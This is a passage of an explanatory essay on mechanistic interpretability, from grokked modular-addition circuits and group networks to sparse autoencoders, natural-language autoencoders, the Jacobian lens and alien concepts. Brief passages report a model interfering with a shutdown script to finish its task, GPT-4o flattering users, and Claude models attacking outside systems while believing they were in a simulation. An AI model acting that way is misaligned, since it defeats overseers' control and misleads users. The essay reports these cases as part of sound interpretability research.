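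They then looked for the intermediate results. If the network follows the identities, somewhere in its hidden layer there should be a combination of neurons whose activity equals $\cos(w(a+b))$, up to scale. They took the combinations that the network's own output weights read from. For frequency 14, one of these came out as

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. Across the five frequencies, the predicted sines and cosines accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in these combinations. A simple formula in a single frequency also accounted for over 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons.

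In the last test, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced its error by 70%. Keeping only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the sines and cosines halved the error, and removing those ten while keeping the rest made the network do worse than random guessing.

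The explanation also accounted for grokking. Knowing which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues measured, at different points in training, how well the network would do with those frequencies alone. The circle method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed low. Accuracy then improved suddenly as the network shed its memorised answers.

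Researchers did recover the algorithm in this case, and a formula and five frequencies replace most of what the 226,000 weights do. But this took a lot of manual work on a toy task, and people probably wouldn't have thought of the network's method themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect, for a task where a person might simply carry digits.

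Other networks also use the circle method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator that learned to add numbers given as pictures. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random weights a network starts with determine which frequencies it adopts. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a change of training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. So someone who understands one network that adds can't assume that the next one works the same way.

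### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Clock arithmetic is a simple example of a group, a collection of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the collection, and each operation has another that undoes it. A harder example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five cards ($S_5$), where, unlike in clock arithmetic, the order of operations matters. Several teams trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two of these shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 14,400 such pairs.

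Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign to each shuffle $a$ a square table of numbers $\rho(a)$, in such a way that multiplying the tables mirrors combining the shuffles: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. They call such an assignment a representation. On this account the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

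$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$ and tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c = ab$. The circle method is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and the score works out as $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Those two representations need 17 independent directions, and the tables that encode the inputs used exactly 17 of a possible 120. They also reported that the hidden layer contained the product $\rho(ab)$ and that deleting the parts they classed as noise did not harm the network's performance.

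Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. It found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial representation that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. In its account, most neurons track where cards go.

Suppose a neuron tracks whether two shuffles together carry a card from place X to place Y. The first shuffle moves the card from X to one of five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which. The second shuffle brings a card to Y, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place that card came from. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel, and the card has gone from X to Y. Otherwise, the sum isn't zero. Neurons of this type output zero for negative sums, so each detects only half of the mismatches, and a second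 neuron with opposite signs detects the rest. The network combines many such facts about where cards did not go, until only one shuffle is possible. Mathematicians call the set of all shuffles that take X to Y a coset, hence the paper's title.

Stander and colleagues tested this by interfering with 128 trained networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero. They also replaced the rule that turns negative sums into zero with one that makes them positive, so that each neuron would detect all the mismatches by itself. Few networks still work after such a change, but these kept perfect accuracy, and their average error fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account doesn't predict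 this.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. For the neurons that track single cards, the reason is simple. A shuffle can be written as a five-by-five table with a 1 wherever a card goes from the column's place to the row's place, and 0 everywhere else. These tables are themselves a representation, and multiplying two of them checks, for each pair of places X and Y, whether the first shuffle moves the card at X to the place from which the second moves a card to Y. A researcher who searches the activations for matrices will therefore find traces of them even if the network only tracks cards. Some neurons follow other, less intuitive families of shuffles, so the two accounts aren't always equivalent.

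### A proof as a test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had described something real but missed how the neurons fit together. In the most common case, a network contains five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each card. The matrix for a shuffle rearranges the arrows just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a complete circuit needs $5 \times 5 = 25$ neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that the way a neuron encodes one of its inputs has this structure if and only if it fits both of the earlier descriptions.

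Their account also solved a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left unsolved. The group has two representations of the same size, and networks learn one of them much more often. The rarer one needs at least ten arrows, and so 100 neurons.

But the earlier explanations had seemed convincing too, and Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than whether theirs looked right. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how well it performs without trying every input. Their method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of shuffles it computes two numbers: $m$, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong answer in the idealised network, and $\delta$, an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could depart from the idealised ones in a way that reduces that lead. Whenever

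$$m > \delta,$$

the real network must give the right answer too. The share of pairs that pass is a proven lower bound on the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes $\delta$ too large. The proof is shorter than an exhaustive check because the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so that a single run gives $m$ for every one of them.

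Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking every pair took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, and the proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. The proof they built from the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the explanation. In some of these, a quantity that should have been the same across all pairs of arrows varied, and in others, some of the pairs were missing. All the networks fitted both older descriptions, so someone relying on those would not have seen that these 45 worked differently.

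Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation if its predictions fail, but successful predictions give weaker support because a rival explanation may predict the same thing. With a proof, by contrast, a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless one may only mean that the researchers were too pessimistic in turning the explanation into a bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the coset explanation.

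Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, predicted part of the result before training. They calculated which directions a network's input tables should end up using from the group's multiplication table alone. For $S_5$ these are 16 of the 120 available, and two sets of 16 are equally good. When they restricted a network to one of these sets from the start, it generalised after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. They also calculated what a network could achieve if its inputs revealed only whether a shuffle is odd or even. Sixty answers would then be equally likely for any question, so no amount of training could raise the network's score above one in sixty.

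Networks that trained without interference finished with a median of 90.5% of their input tables in one of the predicted sets. The prediction was made before the weights existed, so nobody could have tailored it to them. But it covers only how a network encodes its inputs, so explaining what the hidden neurons do with the encoding still requires an account such as Wu's.

### What a faithful explanation has to match

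All of these tests check for explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more gives the same answer as Nanda's network on practically every question. It is behaviourally faithful, but as an explanation of how the network works it is wrong, because nothing in it corresponds to the sines and cosines in the hidden layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation detailed enough to run, with stages that people can locate in the network's layers.

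The circle method meets this standard well but not perfectly. Its intermediate results account for most of the variation in the activations, but 79 neurons don't fit closely. The network's error fell when Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts they could explain, so their explanation describes a slightly better network than the real one. A fully faithful explanation would also reproduce the network's imperfections. This hardly matters for a network that is almost always right, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know when a system will fail.

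The definition requires a close match but doesn't specify how close, or which of the many quantities in the activations an explanation has to match. The two teams could therefore disagree about $S_5$ while both pointing to real patterns in the same activations. Researchers made progress by requiring more of explanations, including an account of how the neurons combine and a measure of how much of the network's performance the explanation can guarantee.

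Recovering the algorithm is therefore possible, but complete access does not guarantee it. The researchers who studied $S_5$ could test every input, had a complete mathematical theory of the task, and worked with networks that had a single hidden layer. Stander and colleagues list these advantages and report that the project was still "quite challenging". The best explanation covered about half of the networks.

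The theory may be the hardest of these advantages to replace. Nanda's team could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians had long known how to break a pattern into waves, and the teams working on $S_5$ used group theory, which was equally well developed. Jonas and Kording could have looked for adders because they knew what an adder is. The networks used no facts about addition or shuffles that people didn't already know. If a network uses knowledge that nobody has, researchers may not know what to look for, and they would have to work out the theory while recovering the algorithm.

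## How much of a large language model can be read

The researchers who recovered algorithms for adding numbers and combining shuffles already knew the mathematics of those tasks. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large language model does. The model takes a text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To do this well, it has to draw on grammar, geography, programming and much else, and it may contain thousands of algorithms.

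Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, thought that people could read even very capable networks. Evan Hubinger described this position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautioned that the description was his own interpretation. Olah had in mind something like decompilation, which turns a program's machine code back into code that a programmer can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Olah thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so someone willing to put in the effort could inspect every neuron.

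The comparison with Linux makes the claim more modest than it sounds. The kernel has tens of millions of lines and probably nobody knows all of it, but each part has someone who can read and repair it. If a language model were like that, recovery and translation would succeed for the whole network, even though each person would learn only a little of it.

Olah also drew a curve of how interpretability changes as models become more capable. It starts high because anyone can read the weights of a very simple model, such as a weighted sum. Olah's theory was that the curve then falls because mediocre networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. More powerful networks form crisper concepts, and the curve rises again. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected a second fall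 around human-level ability, as the concepts stayed crisp but became alien. Hubinger suspected that this second fall depended on the reader being an unaided human, and that a reader with AI assistance might avoid it.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron in a layer computes a single number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the stream.

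The obvious way to carry out Olah's plan is to study neurons one at a time, but most researchers stopped because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with overlapping combinations of neurons.

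Sparse autoencoders try to unpack the combinations. What goes in is an activation $x$ from one layer. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to be close to $x$ while keeping nearly all the entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is then a candidate feature. It arrives without a name, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate it most and decide that it stands for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge.

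Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by putting $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually left the model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao, who had built sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, replied that he basically agreed. Following a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the model's predictions even worse.

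Papers on the method often made the loss look small. The standard measure of prediction error falls very slowly as models improve, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq pointed out that an autoencoder might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the error by less than one unit.

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to show how the parts that an autoencoder identifies produce an answer. They start with one prompt and the token the model produced next. They replace the model's neurons with a simpler stand-in made of sparse features, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the later ones. The result is a diagram with arrows running from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a simplified example. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article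 on the site Hugging Face, reports that Anthropic used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace multi-step reasoning, the planning of rhymes, and circuits for several languages.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even a successful graph omits some of the computation, because the stand-in doesn't reproduce the model exactly. The graphs also don't explain how the model chose which earlier words to draw on, and each covers the prediction of a single token. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for concentrating on such predictions when people use language models to write long answers.

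### Turning activations into English

Somebody still has to interpret the features a sparse autoencoder produces, and its coverage has unpredictable gaps. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by replacing the list of features with a few paragraphs of English.

They used two copies of the model they were studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ from one layer at one token and writes a description $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the activation. Training reduces the error

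$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout design: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is nothing to check the description against directly.

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. After initial practice on summaries of text, the pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

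English text can therefore carry much of the information in an activation, at least when the reader is another copy of the same model. A human may get less out of the text, because the training goal doesn't require the words to mean the same to people as they do to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable through the initial practice and a penalty during training.

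The descriptions also contain made-up details. If the text is about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers distrust the details and look for themes that recur over neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not call implausible descriptions false, because nobody can rule out that the computation involves what they mention.

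Interventions provide better evidence. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. The description of the model's activation at the end of that line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

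Developers have also used the method to learn something new about their own model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In that case, a description of what the activations contained was enough to find the cause. It didn't explain how the model reached its guess about the user, because a description of one layer doesn't include the steps that led to the guess.

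### Words the model is close to producing

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approach the same activations from the output end. After the last layer, a language model uses a fixed table of numbers, $W_U$, to turn the residual stream into a score for every token. Applying this table halfway through often produces nonsense, because the remaining layers haven't done their work yet. The researchers therefore replace all of the remaining layers with one matrix:

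$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction, called a Jacobian, measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would alter the final layer at token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. The method, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies $W_U$ to give a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

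Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* demonstrates the lens by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The open-weight model Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spider" as an unwritten intermediate step. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

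The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these word patterns. When its J-space is suppressed, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. The words in the list therefore contribute to this reasoning, but they are only a small fraction of what the model computes, and most of its features lie outside the J-space.

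In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens produces lists that are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lists mainly show the next word. The basic version also covers only concepts that fit into a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, distinguishes the J-space from the model's actual "cognitive space", which it is hoped the J-space approximates.

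### Why Nanda gave up on reading everything

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, gave up hope of fully reverse-engineering language models before the last two of these methods appeared. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to their July 2025 interview that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead". Nanda had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, he and his Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether their methods helped.

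One reason was that sparse autoencoders, the method the field had put the most effort into, had disappointed. Another was that simpler methods often did as well or better. In one case, a model working through ten maths problems interfered with a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's colleagues first tried the easiest method, which was to read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting. The model had written that being shut down would stop it from finishing the problems. They changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. This stopped the interference completely, so they didn't need to examine the model's activations.

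A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Models sometimes gave inconsistent answers when asked whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number and then asked again with the two elements in reverse order. They selected facts to support each answer.

Nanda also warned about interventions. Researchers in David Bau's group had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, so they seemed to have replaced the fact. Later work suggested that they had instead added a new fact strong enough to override the old one. If someone told the altered model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered Rome. As with the group networks, the explanation had correctly predicted the result of an intervention but was wrong about the mechanism.

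According to Wiblin, Nanda thought the technical and practical barriers to reading language models were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies into deploying human-level or superhuman systems. He didn't argue that the models have no readable algorithms. His view is a serious problem for anyone who needs to understand the models by then, but it is weaker evidence about what people could find with more time.

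### The case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to abandon neurons. The idea of superposition came from a circuit that he and Olah had found in InceptionV1, where a feature for cars appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata now argues that they misread the circuit, because if the network were storing the car feature in the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, and none does.

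The neuron that activated for both cats and cars was apparently responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

The essay's figures for language models are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

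These numbers depend on what counts as one job. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this growth as a single job with offshoots, whereas an earlier researcher might have counted unrelated jobs. He warns against treating the percentages as precise.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions at any moment depend mostly on relatively few neurons. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

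That is an easy test, since random text rarely has much to do with any one neuron. In their harder simulation test, they disabled a neuron, had a model predict its activity token by token from the description, and put the predicted activity in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that weaker ones are harder to describe. Bushnaq's point about error scales also applies to the 2.9%, because a small rise in error can reflect a larger loss of ability.

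Researchers outside Goodfire found something similar a few weeks later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it added "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though it would seem to have two unrelated jobs if one looked only at what activates it. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

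Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%. So newer networks can indeed be easier to read than older ones. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and they were broadly legible at every size, though the small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. This result doesn't fit Olah's explanation for the first fall in his curve, that networks without enough capacity form confused concepts. The confusion in the original network came from its design, and partly from the tools researchers were using.

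These results show no sign of the second fall. If concepts were becoming alien, we would expect a growing share of neurons that nobody can describe, and so far that share seems small even in very large models. This is only weak evidence, however. Hubinger's reader with AI assistance now exists, but an AI agent asked to describe an unfamiliar concept may describe the nearest familiar one instead.

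### What legible parts leave unexplained

Other researchers were less impressed than the online reaction suggested. *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Christopher Potts, a computer scientist at Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

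*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. But Potts couldn't point to a success for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible.

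Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose function someone can name, while Hilton's is about understanding how the whole system works. Someone could have correctly labelled most neurons in Nanda's addition network with the frequency they follow and still not have known that the network used a trigonometric identity to add, because the algorithm was in how the neurons combined. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

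Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection before the essay appeared. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, he describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Language models at the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected English summaries of what activates each neuron-like position in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model gave the wrong answer, some of the strongest activations related to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. Suppressing those activations made the model answer correctly.

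Yudkowsky applauded this as the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thinking, but he pointed out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program. The engineers who built Deep Blue could say exactly what every number in it meant and how changing the number would affect its play. Knowing that a neuron has something to do with Bible verses explains far less. He guessed, without calculating, that interpretability had achieved less than a thousandth of the engineers' level of understanding.

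His standard is demanding, and partial knowledge can be useful without meeting it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as methods that need special training, and that neurons help an auditor find behaviours someone has hidden in the model. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also showed that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous information seem to hide it instead, as Nanda had suspected.

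None of this work produces code for the whole network, which Olah had proposed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders also can't tell whether the techniques work on companies' models with unpublished designs. The post adds that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before anyone observes them. A label based on the texts that activated a neuron in the past may not help much with behaviour nobody has seen yet.

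### Familiar concepts and new knowledge

Olah hoped that people would one day use a network as a microscope. They would train it to predict something, look inside, and learn about the world from what they found. For example, someone might read the knowledge of languages in Google Translate without using it to translate anything.

So far, the tools have found concepts in language models that people already had. Examples include spiders, Texas, rhymes with "grab it", and a mistaken belief about a user's native language. People learned from these results that the model was using the concepts. In the least familiar example, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens could display a protein's biological function when the model had seen only its raw sequence. Few readers could work out the function themselves, but the lens shows it as a word that biologists already use.

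The choice of methods partly explains this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) observes that most interpretability research begins with a concept people have specified, such as truth or refusal, and looks for it in the model. A probe, for example, can't be trained without labels. Such methods are good at finding what humans and models share. Sparse autoencoders don't start from a list of human concepts, but somebody has to name their features afterwards. The Jacobian lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary.

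Better candidates for new knowledge come from networks trained for narrower tasks. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, researchers who looked inside a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease identified a new class of biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. Orgad and colleagues cite the chess concepts that Schut's team extracted from AlphaZero and passed on to human players. People can test both kinds of discovery without the network, by examining patients or playing chess.

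If language models contain knowledge that nobody has, it might be in the parts that the tools can't yet account for, such as the 2–4% of neurons that Cammarata's team doesn't understand or whatever the English descriptions fail to reconstruct. But the tools may also miss things for ordinary reasons. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the researchers' tool missed because it used only the preceding words.

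## Whether a model's concepts can be put into human terms

Some neurons that nobody can describe today may make sense once researchers have a better tool, as the "boat" neuron did. Others may track distinctions that nobody has a concept for. These are the neurons that matter for translation, the argument's third premise, which is that people have, or could form, concepts for the variables in a model's algorithm.

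Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds and can teach it to someone else.

### Concepts people lack and concepts they could never form

Schut and colleagues draw the machine's knowledge $M$ and human knowledge $H$ as overlapping circles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same circles for concepts, $C_M$ and $C_H$, and mark off a smaller region inside the machine's part:

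$$C_A \subseteq C_M \setminus C_H.$$

$C_A$ contains the alien concepts, the untranslatable ones that still affect the model's computation.

| Region | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $M \cap H$ | Both | A fork in chess |
| $H - M$ | Only people | The danger to a large ring of stones, which KataGo often misjudges |
| $M - H$, outside $C_A$ | Only the machine, but people could learn it | The AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters learned |
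| $C_A$ | Only the machine, and people could never learn it | No confirmed example |

People can often form a concept that they lack, or at least lack a word for. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. English speakers call both blue, but they can see the difference and quickly learn the words. People in 1600 lacked the concept of an electric field, which takes longer to learn, but it wasn't alien to them in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

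Other writers use "alien" more loosely. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) calls AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction under the stricter definition.

If even one person learns a concept, it isn't alien, but proving that a concept is alien would require ruling out every explanation, notation and teacher that anyone might come up with. A failed attempt at translation therefore shows at most that people lack the concept now.

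Ayonrinde and Jaburi also soften their definition by calling alien concepts "effectively" untranslatable. A concept that people could grasp only after a thousand years of study might therefore count as alien. The obstacle would then be time, which the argument's fourth premise covers.

If a model had a few alien concepts that hardly affected its behaviour, people could still understand nearly everything it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behaviour, but they offer no argument for this and leave it to later work.

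### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues take seriously the opposite possibility, that a model might represent and use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation. Their sets differ slightly from the ones above. $M$ contains everything the model represents, $H$ is the part of $M$ that people can interpret, and the xeno-representations are the rest, $X = M \setminus H$.

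This definition leaves open whether people could form the missing concept later. Pierucci and colleagues present their proposal as stronger than the claim that AI will have ideas people wouldn't have thought of. But they also hope researchers will locate such representations, then partly translate them, and eventually understand them where possible. So $X$ is closer to $M - H$ than to $C_A$.

Researchers can identify a representation without being able to interpret it. They have identified it if they find a direction in a model's activations, record which inputs activate it, and show what happens when they strengthen or remove it, even if they can't say what it stands for.

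Suppose a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. A person might label it "violated expectation". But the model might follow a more exact rule that covers only some violated expectations, for reasons nobody can state.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate:

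1. Researchers can find the structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
2. Interventions on it show that it matters to the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself remains stable.

They also recommend comparing each intervention with a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance will alter what a model does. Researchers should then check the effect on new data, because a search through thousands of structures and outcomes will turn up some striking relations by chance.

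The first two tests depend on the model, but the third also depends partly on the researchers' tools. The "boat" neuron could have passed the third test until someone looked at the next word. If the researchers who studied clock arithmetic had known no trigonometry, they could have found the directions that carry the sines and cosines and shown that the network needed them, but failed to give them any sensible label. Those directions would have passed all three tests, even though a trigonometry textbook would have explained them. A structure that passes deserves more study, but passing doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding.

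Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. They describe sixteen hypothetical types, such as the "echoid" and the "xenofold". The echoid makes distant words more likely to share a particular letter, a rule they note is arbitrary but easy to state. They also discuss real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation, but warn against treating these as evidence of xeno-representations.

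Their explanation for the lack of cases is that methods that start from human labels mostly find human concepts, so a model's interior may look familiar because of where researchers have searched. They call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. Schut and colleagues made a similar complaint about chess, that people who picked out patterns from AlphaZero's games by hand were still looking at the machine through human concepts.

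This is a good reason not to treat the absence of known cases as proof that there are none, but it isn't evidence that any exist. Some searches also start from the model's own parts. Cammarata's audits examined neurons without preselecting them and left only a few percent unexplained. However, AI agents in the companion study described neurons in ordinary English, so a bias towards familiar concepts could still enter at that step.

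Networks trained on unusual senses are a more promising place than language models to look for concepts that are hard to put into human terms. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds to a smell over time, and a network can learn to recognise odours from those signals. People have few exact words for smells and no natural category for a pattern across a dozen sensors, so such a network may well use distinctions that nobody has named. Chemists could still study which molecules it groups together and perhaps find out why.

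Other supposed examples exist only on paper. If a model represents love by the list of numbers $z_A$ and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by $z_B$, then halfway between them lies the point

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z_A + \tfrac{1}{2}z_B.$$

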